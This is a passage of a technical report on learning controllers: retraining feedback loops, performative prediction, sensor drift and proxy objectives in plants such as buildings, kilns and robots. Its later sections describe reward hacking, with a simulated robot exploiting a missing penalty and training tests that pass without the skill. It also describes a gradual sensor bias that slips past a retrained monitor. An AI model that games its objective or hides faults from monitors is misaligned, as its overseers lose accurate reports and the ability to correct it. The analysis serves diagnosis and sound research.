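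In the costly case, a false model that the data don't rule out never underestimates the lowest cost of controlling the plant. Mete, Singh and Kumar (2022) explain why in *Augmented RBMLE-UCB Approach for Adaptive Control of Linear Quadratic Systems*. Such a model must correctly predict the plant's cost under the gain that is optimal for the model. A different gain may be better for the plant, so the plant's true lowest cost can't be higher than the model's.

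Kumar and Becker used this in 1982 to design a remedy. Their controller chooses the model that minimises

α(t)·(lowest predicted cost) + (sum of squared prediction errors),

where α(t) grows without limit, but more slowly than t. In the table's example, the difference between the two sums of errors stops changing once the gain is 0.3. The cost term keeps growing, so the controller eventually tries the cheaper model, which is the true one. If a cheap model turns out to be false, its errors accumulate in proportion to t and outweigh its advantage.

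Optimism can also lead the controller to choose a wrong model. With records from a gain of 0.7, it would choose the earlier rival model (a = 0.71, b = 0.3) over the true one, because the rival's lowest cost, 1.77, is lower. Acting on the rival would reduce the gain to 0.33 and raise the actual cost from 2.0 to about 4.7 until new readings showed that the model was wrong. An hour of this might be tolerable in a building but might not be in an aircraft.

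Mete and colleagues simulated several remedies on plants including a Boeing 747 and a drone. A version of the optimistic method performed much better than two popular alternatives, but only slightly better than adding noise to the commands. Unlike the optimistic method, adding noise requires a controller already known to stabilise the plant. For an existing plant with a working controller, adding noise therefore seems to give most of the benefit.

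Modern reinforcement learning has a similar weakness. Mete and colleagues point out that many systems fit a world model to past experience and then train their policy inside it, which closely resembles certainty equivalence. Adding optimism to one of these systems, DreamerV3, raised its average score on a set of Atari games from 97% to 153% of the human level, but made no difference on Montezuma's Revenge, a game known for requiring long exploration.

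### Freezing a network trained under another controller

Freezing a controller doesn't avoid these problems if engineers trained it on records from a different controller. Lippi (2026) distinguishes three errors in *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed*. The closed-loop identification error is the bias that arises when commands respond to disturbances. The action error appears when the frozen network starts to act and moves the plant into states missing from its training data. The tracking error remains when the network learns in service and follows a best setting that keeps moving.

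For learning in service, Lippi derives the condition λmax(Γ) < 2/L, where Γ is the matrix of learning rates, λmax(Γ) is its largest eigenvalue, and L is the greatest curvature of the loss with respect to the parameters. With one parameter θ and a loss of L·θ²/2, each update multiplies θ by 1 − γ·L, so learning converges when the rate γ is between 0 and 2/L. The same algebra applies to the simple water loop, which was stable for gains between 0 and 2.

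The condition has limited practical use. Lippi's proof assumes that the plant has settled before each update, so the formula does not include the plant's speed. A learning rate could satisfy the condition and still be too fast for a slow plant. The curvature L is also impractical to compute during operation. In his simulations, Lippi instead limits the size of each gradient, which he describes as an empirical rule of thumb.

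The test is very small. Lippi simulated an exoskeleton joint with the equation

x(t+1) = 1.05·x(t) + 0.15·x(t)³ + u(t) + w(t).

Lippi calls this model a Duffing oscillator, although it has a single state and the classical oscillator has two, position and velocity. He first had a simple controller follow a gentle wave of size 0.3, and trained a network of eight neurons on 150 samples from that run. He then added the network's output to the simple controller's commands and asked for much larger movements.

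The frozen network diverged in 64 of 100 runs. The averages below cover only the other 36, so they overstate its performance.

| Controller | Mean squared tracking error |
|---|---|
| Simple controller alone | 0.204 |
| With the frozen network | 0.122 |
| With a network that learns in service, gradients limited | 0.0044 |
| The same, learning too slowly | 0.71 |
| The same, learning fast without the limit | 19.3 |

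The figure for slow learning has a variance of 14, so a few very bad runs probably account for most of it. The failures at both ends still fit the argument for time-scale separation.

The test is weaker evidence that the network spoiled its own data. The cubic term is about 1% of the linear one at a deviation of 0.3, so the training data contained almost no trace of it, but it is more than half the linear term at a deviation of 2. Lippi, not the network, then asked for the larger movements. Any model trained on the gentle wave would have had to extrapolate, with or without feedback, and training on larger waves might have prevented much of the failure.

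Lippi identified a model with a method designed to remove the bias caused by feedback, then froze the model. The error was still 0.212, no better than with the simple controller alone. Classical model-reference adaptive control, which used no neural network, reached an error of 0.0062, close to the best result in the table. In this small test, most of the improvement came from learning during operation, and the neural network added little.

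## Retraining loops in which the deployed model changes its own data

When a frozen model fails because it moves the plant into unfamiliar conditions, engineers can retrain it on data collected while it is in service. But each new version also changes how the plant behaves, so its training data are out of date as soon as engineers install it. Repeated retraining may oscillate, diverge or settle, possibly on the worst model available.

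Take the building that pre-cools at night. A model forecasts the next afternoon's cooling demand, and the plant stores cold overnight in proportion to the forecast. Suppose demand would be 100 kilowatts without pre-cooling, and each kilowatt of forecast removes half a kilowatt of demand. With a forecast of θ, demand is then

y = 100 − 0.5·θ.

The first model learned from records without pre-cooling, so it forecasts 100. Demand falls to 50. A month later, the retrained model forecasts 50 and demand rises to 75. The next forecasts are 75, 62.5 and 68.75, approaching 66.7, where the forecast equals demand.

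If each kilowatt of forecast removes 1.2 kilowatts of demand instead, forecast and demand would match at 45.5 kilowatts, but retraining never reaches that value. Starting from 50, the successive forecasts are 40, 52, 37.6, 54.9 and 34.1, and the swings grow until the equipment reaches a limit. Each retraining multiplies the difference from 45.5 by −1.2, just as too high a gain multiplies a temperature deviation.

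### Telling the two kinds of shift apart

A change in the data is an endogenous shift if the controller's actions caused it, and an exogenous shift if something else did. Suppose average afternoon demand falls from 100 to 60 kilowatts after the forecaster goes into service. Pre-cooling may have caused the fall, but so may tenants moving out. Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024) point out in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* that standard drift detectors, which raise an alarm when incoming data change, can't tell the two kinds of shift apart.

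The most reliable evidence comes from switching the pre-cooling off at random times. If demand over the same period averages 60 kilowatts with pre-cooling and 90 without it, pre-cooling accounts for 30 kilowatts of the fall and outside causes for 10. A building's structure can hold cold for more than a day, so engineers should switch pre-cooling on or off for whole weeks rather than single nights. An owner with several similar buildings could instead install the forecaster in stages and use the remaining buildings for comparison. Ordinary records rarely separate the effect of pre-cooling from outside causes, because a new model is often introduced just as the season changes.

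Gower-Winter and colleagues automate a test of this kind for classifiers, which sort incoming items into classes. For a trial period, their method replaces the classifier's answers with a fixed pattern of labels and then swaps the labels. If items become more common wherever they receive a particular label, the labels are influencing the data. In simulations, longer trials detected more of the influence. The method raised false alarms in 0% to 20% of runs, depending on the settings. The researchers consider this low, but they set each test's significance level at 1%.

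Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, shows that engineers can estimate the strength of the feedback from the retraining history. The forecasts 100, 50 and 75 change by −50 and then by +25, and the ratio of the changes is −0.5, the feedback in the example. Engineers could then calculate the settling point of 66.7 without waiting for further retraining. This also works when the loop is diverging. But if new tenants add 10 kilowatts between the two retrainings, the third forecast is 85 and the ratio becomes −0.7. The method therefore requires an environment that is otherwise constant, and engineers are often unsure whether it is.

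### Stable models and optimal models

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave retraining loops their standard mathematical form. A function D, the distribution map, assigns to each model θ the distribution of data D(θ) that appears once the model is in use. If ℓ(z; θ) is the loss of model θ on a data point z, the model's performative risk is its average loss on its own data:

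PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over z drawn from D(θ).

Repeated risk minimisation is the idealised form of retraining. Each new model is the one that would have had the lowest average loss on the data its predecessor produced:

θ(t+1) = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over z drawn from D(θ(t)).

A model is performatively stable if this step returns the same model, which means that no other model has a lower risk on the data that the stable model produces. A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk, which is measured for each model on the data that it produces itself.

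The stable and optimal forecasts can differ even in a simple example. Perdomo and colleagues consider a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. Suppose the probability of heads is 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.2·θ when the forecast is 0.5 + θ. The stable forecast has θ = 0.25 and exactly equals the probability of heads. The optimal forecast has θ = 0.33. It slightly overstates the probability of heads, but it also makes the coin more biased and so easier to predict, which lowers the mean squared error from 0.188 to 0.183.

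Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that it is much easier to confirm that a model is stable than that it is optimal. Engineers can check stability by installing the model, retraining it once and seeing whether it changes. To check optimality, they would have to know how the plant behaves under every alternative model. An operator who reports that retraining no longer changes the model has therefore shown only that it is stable.

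### When retraining converges

The convergence condition uses three numbers:

- *Sensitivity, ε*: how far the data can move when the model moves by one unit. Perdomo and colleagues measure this with the earth mover's distance, the average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other.
- *Smoothness, β*: how much the slope of the loss, as a function of the model, can change when a data point moves by one unit.
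- *Curvature, γ*: the least amount by which that slope rises when the model moves by one unit.

With one parameter, the argument is short. Let G(θ) be the model that retraining produces from the data of θ. At G(θ), the average slope of the loss on those data is zero. Now replace them with the data of another model, θ′. The data move by at most ε·|θ − θ′| on average, so the slope at G(θ) moves away from zero by at most β·ε·|θ − θ′|. Since the slope changes by at least γ for each unit the model moves, the new minimum can't be far away:

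|G(θ) − G(θ′)| ≤ (εβ/γ)·|θ − θ′|.

If ε is below γ/β, each retraining brings any two models closer together, so every starting point leads to the same stable model. The ratio εβ/γ determines how quickly they converge. When it is 0.5, seven retrainings reduce the distance from the stable model to under 1% of its initial value, but when it is 0.9, this takes 44 retrainings, or more than three and a half years of monthly retraining.

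In the pre-cooling example, with half the squared error as the loss, β and γ are both 1 and ε is the demand that each kilowatt of forecast removes. Retraining therefore converges when ε is 0.5 but not when it is 1.2, which matches the calculation.

Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail if any of the assumptions does not hold, and plants can easily break two of them. One is that small changes in the model cause only small changes in the data. Suppose a building pre-cools at full power if the forecast is 80 or more and otherwise not at all, and that demand is 60 with pre-cooling and 100 without it. A forecast of 100 leads to a demand of 60, and a forecast of 60 leads to a demand of 100. Monthly retraining alternates between these two forecasts forever because no stable forecast exists.

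The other condition is that the loss must curve. If the loss is proportional to a setting, the best setting is always at one end of the permitted range, and a tiny change in the data can move it to the other end. In one of the paper's examples, retraining jumps between 1 and −1 however weak the feedback is. Energy costs are often roughly proportional to use, so an optimiser that minimises only the bill could behave like this.

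### A loop that converges to the worst setting

Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, give an example in which retraining converges and performance still gets worse at every step. Their loss is

ℓ(z; θ) = −β·θ·z + γ·θ²/2,

and the data have a mean of ε·θ. One could read this as a pump that runs at speed θ through a heat exchanger. The term γ·θ²/2 is the cost of pumping, and z is the heat recovered per unit of speed, worth β. Faster water keeps the pipes cleaner, so z rises with θ.

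Each month, engineers calculate the best speed from the last month's value of z. Setting the slope −β·z + γ·θ to zero gives a new speed of β·z/γ. Since z was ε times the old speed, each retraining multiplies the speed by εβ/γ. The performative risk, which takes the effect on the pipes into account, is (γ/2 − εβ)·θ². With β = γ = 1, this gives:

| Retrainings | Speed at ε = 0.8 | Risk at ε = 0.8 | Speed at ε = 1.2 | Risk at ε = 1.2 |
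|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −0.30 | 1 | −0.70 |
| 1 | 0.80 | −0.19 | 1.20 | −1.01 |
| 2 | 0.64 | −0.12 | 1.44 | −1.45 |
| 5 | 0.33 | −0.03 | 2.49 | −4.33 |
| 10 | 0.11 | −0.003 | 6.19 | −26.8 |

Lower risk is better, and a negative value is a net gain. At ε = 0.8 the loop converges to a pump speed of zero, where the pump is off and there is no gain. This is the worst speed available, and the best is the highest that the equipment allows. At ε = 1.2 the loop diverges, but the gain grows with every retraining until the pump reaches its limit. The diverging loop performs better in this example, so convergence is not evidence of good performance.

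The engineers mistakenly treat the cleanliness of the pipes as a fact about the plant, when it is partly a result of their own setting. Each cut in speed makes the pipes dirtier, which seems to justify the next cut. Including the effect on z changes the slope of the risk from (γ − εβ)·θ to (γ − 2εβ)·θ. Retraining therefore converges to the worst setting whenever ε lies between γ/(2β) and γ/β.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that stable and optimal models lie close together when feedback is weak. Miller and colleagues show that the bound on this distance can be too loose to be useful. In the pump example, the bound is 1.6 at ε = 0.8, but speeds range only from 0 to 1, so no two can differ by more than 1.

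Miller and colleagues propose estimating how the data respond to the model, then optimising with that response included. For a pump, this could take just two runs. Speeds of 1 and 0.8 give z values of 0.8 and 0.64, which shows that z is 0.8 times the speed and that faster is better. They note that control engineers call this approach certainty equivalence. It therefore shares the weakness described in the previous section, since the estimated response may be wrong at speeds nobody has tried.

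### When the policy changes the plant's dynamics

A controller can also alter how the plant responds from one step to the next. Suppose that harder control of the chilled-water loop, x(t+1) = a·x(t) + u(t), disturbs the rest of the cooling system, so that a = 0.9 + 0.3·k, where k is the gain. Engineers measure a each month and set k equal to it, which should remove any deviation in one step. They start with a cautious gain of 0.2, measure a = 0.96 and install a gain of 0.96. This raises a to 1.19, so 23% of each deviation remains after one step. The next two retrainings reduce this to 7% and then 2%, and the gain approaches 1.29.

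If a rose by 1.1 for each unit of gain instead of 0.3, the engineers would measure a = 1.12 at the start and set the gain to 1.12. The true a would then become 2.13, and deviations would grow by about 1% per step, making the control loop unstable after a single retraining. As with slow learning, the loop has to be stable under each successive model, even if the models converge.

Cai, Han and Cao (2024), in *Performative Control for Linear Dynamical Systems*, carry the idea of performative stability over to linear control. In their model,

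x(t+1) = A(t)·x(t) + B·u(t) + w(t),

where the matrix A(t) is a fixed matrix A plus a random disturbance whose distribution depends on the policy. The policy combines ordinary feedback with a learned correction for recent values of w. Unlike the data in the earlier theory, the states of a plant depend on one another, because a change in A at one step affects every later state.

Cai and colleagues prove that a unique stable policy exists if a weighted sum of the plant's sensitivities to the policy across time steps is small enough. Early steps carry more weight because their effects have longer to spread. If the dynamics are strongly stable, these effects die out, and a small unweighted sum is enough. If the dynamics are unstable, the effects grow, so the plant must react much less to the policy in early steps than in late ones. Under their main condition, a retraining method based on gradient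 descent also converges to the stable policy.

The theory does not cover the water example. It keeps the feedback gain fixed and learns only the correction for disturbances. The policy-dependent part of A has an average of zero, so the policy can change how erratic the dynamics are but can't shift them in one direction, as wear or fouling would. Cai and colleagues suggest choosing a new fixed gain if the average shifts, but in the water loop the new gain would shift it again. They tested the method on stock investment rather than a physical plant.

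### What the 2026 papers add

No single model is stable in the example where the forecasts alternate between 60 and 100. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, avoid this problem by allowing a mixture of models. A mixture is stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on the data that the mixture produced. They prove that a large family of online learning algorithms always reaches such a mixture, however strongly or abruptly the data respond to the deployed model.

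The family consists of no-regret algorithms. An algorithm's regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed model in hindsight. For a no-regret algorithm, regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, even if each round's data depend on the model just installed. The average regret per round therefore tends to zero, which is almost exactly the definition of a stable mixture. The rest of the proof shows that random differences between observed and expected losses average out.

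Retraining on the building's entire history, instead of only the last month, belongs to this family. The forecasts become 100, 80, 73.3, 80, 76 and 80, closing in on 80. The error falls from 40 kilowatts a month to about 20, and no constant forecast would have done better on the accumulated data. However, demand still switches between 60 and 100 from month to month, so the plant is not steady even though the mixture is mathematically stable. Farina and Perdomo also say that stability doesn't imply good performance.

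Their first method may need very many releases, which is a problem because a company can usually collect data much faster than it can approve and install a model. In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) reduce the number to roughly d·log(1/ε), where d is the number of parameters and ε now stands for the permitted error. They also show that no method can do much better for high accuracy on the least favourable plants. Ignoring constants and smaller factors, a model with ten parameters and a permitted error of 0.001 needs about 70 releases, or nearly six years at one a month. For a neural network with thousands of parameters, this kind of guarantee seems unattainable at any realistic rate of release.

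They also prove that when εβ/γ, in the earlier notation, is at most 1, engineers can replace the mixture with a single model, the average of its members. This doesn't work in the on–off building, where the average forecast is about 80. Installing that forecast permanently would give a constant demand of either 60 or 100, so the next retraining would change the forecast.

Most plants also change for reasons unrelated to the model. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) combines both kinds of shift by letting a share α of the data come from a source the model can't affect. Each retraining then multiplies the distance from the current stable model by at most (1 − α)·εβ/γ, so outside data weaken the feedback. If half of the building's records came from floors without pre-cooling, the feedback of −1.2 would fall to −0.6 and retraining would converge. But the forecast would settle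 at 62.5 kilowatts, which would be wrong for both groups of floors, since demand scaled to the whole building would be 25 kilowatts on the pre-cooled floors and 100 on the others.

The stable model also moves when the outside data change, and retraining follows it with a delay. If each retraining removes only a tenth of the remaining distance, the installed model can trail the stable one by ten times the distance that the stable one moves in a month. Lee and Zrnic tested this on credit records with simulated reactions. A larger share of outside data improved the results when those data stayed fixed, but worsened them when the data changed at random in every round.

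### How far the theory fits machines

The theory grew out of work on loans, school interventions and online recommendations, where a model affects many people. Compared with people, machines fit some of its assumptions better and others worse.

The basic version assumes that the same model always produces the same data, whatever ran before it, but a plant's data also depend on earlier models. If the building's structure holds enough cold that demand moves only halfway to its new level before the next retraining, the feedback of −1.2 becomes −0.1 and the forecasts converge quickly. Where demand adjusts fully between retrainings, engineers can get the same effect by moving only halfway to each retrained model. Neither works if the feedback is positive. At +1.2, halving the step only reduces the growth to 10% a month.

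Hardt proposes a penalty on large predictions. It can control positive feedback of any strength, but it leaves a bias, much as leakage does in an adaptive law. With the feedback of −1.2 and a penalty of half the squared forecast, the building's forecast settles at 37 kilowatts while demand is 56. In his model, engineers can correct the bias afterwards if they know the strength of the feedback.

Wear is harder to handle, because a valve that one model has worn out does not recover when engineers reinstall the previous model. Farina and Perdomo's first paper allows the data to depend in any way on the whole history of models, but its guarantee is weaker. The sequence of models does at least as well, on average, as any single model would have done on the same worn plant. The guarantee doesn't cover how well another model might have done by causing less wear.

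Outcomes for people commonly jump because institutions act on thresholds. Farina and Perdomo cite public schools in Wisconsin, where the likelihood of graduation jumps at the cutoff below which the school intervenes. Plants have thresholds too, but engineers often choose them and can remove them. If the building pre-cooled in proportion to its forecast instead of switching fully on at 80, a stable forecast would exist. Engineers may also be able to calculate the sensitivity ε from physics, which nobody can do for a population of borrowers.

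The assumptions about the loss are harder to satisfy in a control loop, because the loss rises without limit as the gain approaches the edge of stability, so no fixed β covers all gains. Mixtures of models are also riskier in a plant, which has to run them one after another, whereas a school can apply different models to different students. Switching between controllers can destabilise a loop even if each controller is stable.

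These papers show how retraining loops can behave, but none of them measures ε on a working plant, so they don't show how often industrial controllers get close to the limit.

### Many controllers answering one signal

Other controllers may react to a deployed model, though they don't game it as loan applicants might. Suppose a mobile robot predicts where nearby robots will go and keeps a safety margin as large as its likely prediction error. Conformal prediction sets that margin from recorded errors. With 99 past errors and a target of 95%, the margin is the 95th smallest error, and a new error drawn from the same conditions will stay within it at least 95% of the time. But once the robot keeps a wider margin, the others move differently, and the recorded errors no longer represent current conditions.

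Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, repeatedly recalculate the margin from data gathered under the latest controller. They prove that the margin converges if its sensitivity to the robots' movements, multiplied by the movements' sensitivity to the margin, is below 1. Suppose the margin would be one metre if nothing reacted to it, and each metre of margin adds 0.6 metres to the prediction errors. Starting from one metre, the margin becomes 1.6, then 1.96, and eventually settles at 2.5. If each metre added 1.1 metres instead, the margin would grow until the robot had no room to move.

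In simulations with two and three robots, the method raised success rates by up to 9.6% compared with other methods based on conformal prediction. The proof assumes that a slightly wider margin changes the movements only slightly, an assumption that can fail when a robot switches from passing on the left to passing on the right. The other robots in the model follow fixed rules, so only one robot is learning.

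The feedback can be much stronger when many controllers respond to the same signal. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe drivers leaving a concert who all follow a navigation system to the fastest road and block it. Electricity prices can have the same effect on buildings. Suppose the grid operator sets the next price from current demand, adding one cent for every extra 1,000 kilowatts. Each building cuts its demand by one kilowatt for every cent the price rises. With 500 buildings, a disturbance in the price changes sign and halves at each step. With 1,000, it keeps changing sign but stays the same size, and with 1,200 it grows by 20% at each step.

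Roozbehani, Dahleh and Mitter analysed this arrangement in *Volatility of Power Grids under Real-Time Pricing* (2012). They found that prices become more volatile, and eventually unstable, as the ratio of consumers' price response to producers' rises. In the example, this ratio is the number of buildings divided by 1,000. A trial in one building would reveal almost nothing, since that building contributes only 0.001 to the ratio.

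Learning can raise the ratio even if no buildings are added. If 1,000 controllers each begin with a response of 0.5 kilowatts per cent and learn to exploit cheap hours until they reach 1.2 kilowatts per cent, the grid goes from stable to unstable, although each controller has only lowered its own bill. The grid operator could move the price only halfway to its new value at each step, which would give a feedback of −0.1 at a ratio of 1.2. But the price would then respond more slowly to a real shortage.

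Retraining loops can also interact. According to Farina and Perdomo's paper on online algorithms, earlier work guaranteed convergence for several learners if the squares of their values of εβ/γ added up to less than 1. If each value is 0.3, the guarantee covers at most eleven learners. Farina and Perdomo remove the limit on the number of learners by again accepting a mixture, this time of joint choices by all the learners. No learner could then lower its own average loss by switching to one fixed model. This still allows a thousand buildings to move their load into the same cheap hour one day and out of it the next.

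## How the objective being optimised drifts from the one intended

A controller can be stable, have an accurate model of its plant and stay the same after each retraining, and still produce a result its owners don't want. Most of the failures described so far eventually show up as an oscillation or a large error in the quantity the controller optimises. Objective drift may never show up this way, because the quantity itself no longer matches what the owners want.

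The name covers three separate faults. Suppose the cooling plant's controller minimises the electricity on the meter while keeping the offices at 22 degrees.

- *The written objective changes*: an engineer, or the controller's own software, changes the target from 22 to 24 degrees.
- *The measurement changes*: the target is still 22, but the thermometer now reads a degree too low.
- *The objective stops tracking the result*: the target and the thermometer are both correct, but the controller has found that it saves electricity by switching the chillers on and off forty times a day, which wears them out.

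Engineers can tell these faults apart by comparing the current settings with a copy from the day of commissioning and testing the sensors against a reference instrument. If both checks pass and the owners are still unhappy, the objective leaves something out. Retraining repairs none of these faults, because every new version learns from the same target, thermometer and meter. The remedies for parameter drift do not help either, because they keep the controller's parameters correct for the objective it already has.

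### A sensor that reads too high

Sawmills dry timber in kilns full of warm, moist air. If the air is too dry, the surface of the wood shrinks faster than the inside and cracks. Suppose a controller holds the humidity reading at 60%, but the sensor's reading drifts upward by 0.1 percentage points a day. After 30 days, the sensor reads 3 points too high, so the controller has lowered the real humidity to 57%, and the recorded error is still zero.

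Without feedback, the reading would have risen to 63% and someone might have noticed. Instead, the controller dries the air until the reading is back near the setpoint, which hides the sensor error. Suppose the settled loop corrects the humidity by L points for each point the reading deviates from the setpoint. A sensor error of s then changes the reading by s/(1 + L) and the real humidity by −s·L/(1 + L). With L = 9 and s = 3, the reading rises by only 0.3 points while the air becomes 2.7 points drier. A PID controller keeps correcting until the reading matches the setpoint, so the real humidity is off by the full sensor error. Tighter control therefore makes the fault harder to detect from the reading, and an alarm set 2 points either side of the setpoint never sounds.

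The commands carry some information, but not enough. Once the kiln has settled, the reading is

r = g·u + d + s,

where u is the command to the humidifier, g is the effect of that command, d is the humidity that comes from the wood and the weather, and s is the sensor's error. Only the sum d + s appears in the equation. A sensor that reads 3 points too high and a load of wetter wood produce the same records, and a controller whose model contains d but not s will conclude that the wood is wetter. This is a believable conclusion, because the wood really does vary. In a kiln fitted with a thermal camera, the timber was dry at the end of August, after the summer break, and wetter in early September, according to RISE's *Measurement of wood moisture content in a continuous timber kiln*, from the Swedish research institute of that name.

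Probing doesn't help here, although it did with the rival models of the water plant, because extra variation in u would determine g but leave d and s as a single sum. To separate them, engineers need a second measurement. If two sensors measure the same air, the humidity cancels out of the difference between their readings, leaving the difference between their errors. If each hourly reading has random noise of 1 point and engineers compare daily averages, the difference has noise of about 0.29 points. A drift of 0.1 points a day in one sensor exceeds three times that noise on the ninth day, when the air is still less than a point too dry.

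When two sensors disagree, comparing them doesn't show which is wrong, but a third can identify the faulty one if it agrees with the other. Sensors of the same make in the same dusty duct may drift together, so that their readings agree but are all wrong. An occasional check with a different kind of instrument detects this shared error.

### Retraining on a fault until it looks normal

Learning makes the fault harder to find because the system also learns what counts as normal. Suppose engineers add a monitor that predicts the humidifier's command from the weather and the amount of timber, and sounds an alarm when the actual command differs by the equivalent of 2 points of humidity. If they never retrain the monitor, the alarm sounds on day 20. If they retrain it every week on the previous week's records, it compares each command with ones that are, on average, at most about ten days older.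 The difference then never exceeds roughly 1 point, so the alarm stays silent however far the sensor drifts.

A failing machine can hide in the same way. Suppose a new pump delivers the required flow at 50% of full power, and wear removes 4% of its original capacity each month. A controller that relearns the pump's strength keeps the flow exactly right by asking for more power:

| Months in service | Remaining capacity | Power needed for the same flow |
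|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% |
| 6 | 76% | 66% |
| 12 | 52% | 96% |
| 13 | 48% | 104% (not available) |

The flow is correct for a year, then falls short within weeks. An ordinary PID controller would also mask the wear by raising the power, but a fixed limit on its command would warn the operators months ahead. If engineers retrain the limit along with everything else, 96% becomes the normal power for this pump.

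The controller has evidence of the wear, because its own estimate of the pump's strength has halved. Such an estimate measures wear well if someone compares it with its value at commissioning rather than with last month's. The petrol engines described earlier make this kind of comparison when they turn on a warning light because a learned fuel correction has reached its preset limit.

An attacker who can slowly bias a sensor can exploit the same weakness. A sudden false reading would trigger an alarm, but a retrained monitor classifies a gradual bias as normal, and the controller itself then moves the plant in response to the false readings. The same defences apply, but the reference instrument and the commissioning records must also be kept where the attacker can't change them.

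Robots face this problem too. Grover and colleagues list eight barriers to running large models on robots and other devices outside the data centre. One is "long-horizon drift", the gradual loss of calibration, position estimates and clock synchronisation.

### RISE's trial with a simulated timber kiln

RISE tested whether AI agents would notice a humidity sensor gradually drifting from the correct values, according to the Swedish trade publication Elektroniktidningen. The agents had to monitor a timber kiln in a simulated sawmill, diagnose faults and request actions within fixed limits. None of the models identified the fault, and the simulated timber was damaged without any alarm going off.

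The trial is part of OTTO, a project on connecting industrial control systems safely to modern IT. Vinnova's *Operational Technology for Reliable Interoperability* (2026) lists the project's budget as 11.8 million Swedish kronor and its dates as April 2026 to April 2029, so this was an early result.

It is hard to know how much to conclude from the failure, because Elektroniktidningen doesn't name the models, give the number of runs, or report a comparison with a human operator or a simple statistical check. The most important missing detail is which measurements the agents could see. If they had only one humidity reading and no independent way to check it, the equation above applies and no agent could have distinguished a bad sensor from wetter wood. If they also had a second sensor, or the weight of the timber, the failure is much stronger evidence about the models. Joakim Eriksson, who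 built the simulator, seems to lean towards the first explanation, as he told Elektroniktidningen that an agent is only as good as what its tools let it see.

RISE proposes attaching descriptions to the data that specify what each sensor measures, where it sits, its unit and which values are reasonable. Elektroniktidningen gives the example of a temperature of 50 degrees, which is normal in a kiln but could mean a serious fault in a cooling system. Such descriptions would help an agent catch absurd readings, but they would do little against the drift in the worked example, where the reading is a reasonable 60% every day of the month. Catching that drift would require the description to include which other measurement should agree with this one.

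Sawmills want timber with the right moisture content, and the humidity of the air is only a proxy for it, so a controller with a perfect humidity sensor could still dry the timber badly. *New Technology for Smarter Timber Drying*, from Sweden's academy of engineering sciences (IVA), says that drying is often controlled with limited information about the timber's actual moisture, which leads to over-drying, wasted energy and defects. RISE explains that Swedish kilns rarely use probes that measure the wood during drying, because workers would have to attach and remove them for every batch. Thermal cameras may supply some of the missing information, and they would also provide the independent check needed on the humidity sensor.

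### An objective that tracked the result until the controller improved

A proxy is a quantity that stands in for the wanted result. Engineers usually choose one because it tracked the result well in the past, but that was under the old controller.

Suppose the cooling plant's electricity costs €100 on an average day, minus €0.50 for each chiller start, because stopping a chiller whenever the water is cold enough saves power. Each start also causes €2 of wear, which nobody meters. The old controller made about three starts a day, so electricity cost €98.50 and wear €6, a total of €104.50. Over the year, the weather moved the electricity cost between about €60 and €140 a day while the wear barely changed, so in the old records the bill tracked the total cost almost perfectly. A new controller that minimises the bill makes as many starts as it can, say 40 a day. The bill falls 19% to €80, but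 the wear rises to €80, which brings the total to €160.

The measurements were correct and the objective was unchanged. The old controller never visited the states in which the bill and the total cost move in opposite directions. A more capable optimiser is more likely to find such states. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Bora, 2026) reviews a study by Pan and colleagues, which found that more capable agents exploited faulty rewards more, sometimes with an abrupt change in behaviour.

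Bora's study follows one learning controller for a simulated humanoid robot through four stages and 13,500 rounds of training on a laptop. He defines a proxy divergence as a case in which the computed quantity indicates success although the physical target has not been met. In his clearest example, he had removed the penalty for twisting the robot's waist because the penalty came from the settings of a different robot that turns at the hips. The waist then stayed at its 45-degree limit for every step of the test. This version still logged better figures than the corrected one, with a reward of 27.4 against 25.7 and falls in 2.8% of cases against 5.3%.

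The same explanation applies to any setting that the objective leaves out. Twisting the waist had a small side effect on the reward and nothing opposed it, so the best twist was at one end of the range. Suppose the side effect is worth 0.1 per radian. Adding a penalty of μ·q², where q is the twist in radians, moves the best value to 0.1/(2μ), which is 29 degrees with μ = 0.1 and 3 degrees with μ = 1. Bora's final version instead gives the waist a target and rewards the robot for reaching it. In the cooling plant, the equivalent would be to set a target for the number of chiller starts.

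Objectives that square the error also barely penalise small errors. Bora's robot was supposed to stand still when it received a command of zero, and its reward for drifting at speed v was exp(−v²/0.25). At 0.2 metres per second it still received 0.85 out of 1, and it crept forward on every such command. Close to zero, the penalty grows with the square of the speed, so any side benefit proportional to speed outweighs it at low enough speeds. If drifting brought a benefit of 1 per metre per second, the best speed would be about 0.13 metres per second. Bora added a penalty of 1.5 per metre per second, which exceeds such a benefit at every speed, and the drift fell to between 0.01 and 0.04 metres per second. Many industrial controllers also minimise squared errors, so they may settle at a small permanent deviation if it saves energy.

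### Tests that pass when the skill is missing

Bora argues that people look for this problem only in the reward, although the other numbers that guide training are proxies too. He trained a robot to lift one leg by following a movement he had designed by hand. The software made the movement larger whenever the error, averaged over ten joints and the whole movement, was below 0.25 radians. The robot kept both feet on the floor. The hip that should have lifted the leg missed its target by 1.03 radians (59 degrees), but the logged average error was only 0.06 to 0.07 radians.

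The failure barely showed in the average because one joint missing by 1.03 radians for about 30% of the movement adds only 1.03 × 0.3/10, or 0.03. The hip alone would have failed the test only if it had missed by 8.3 radians, which is more than a full turn. The software raised the difficulty seven times, about as fast as its settings allowed, and the test never blocked an increase. A test that everything passes provides no information, so Bora recommends counting how often a test blocks an increase and distrusting any test that never does. He also recommends testing the largest error instead of the average, and checking the outcome directly, in this case whether the lifted foot carries almost no weight.

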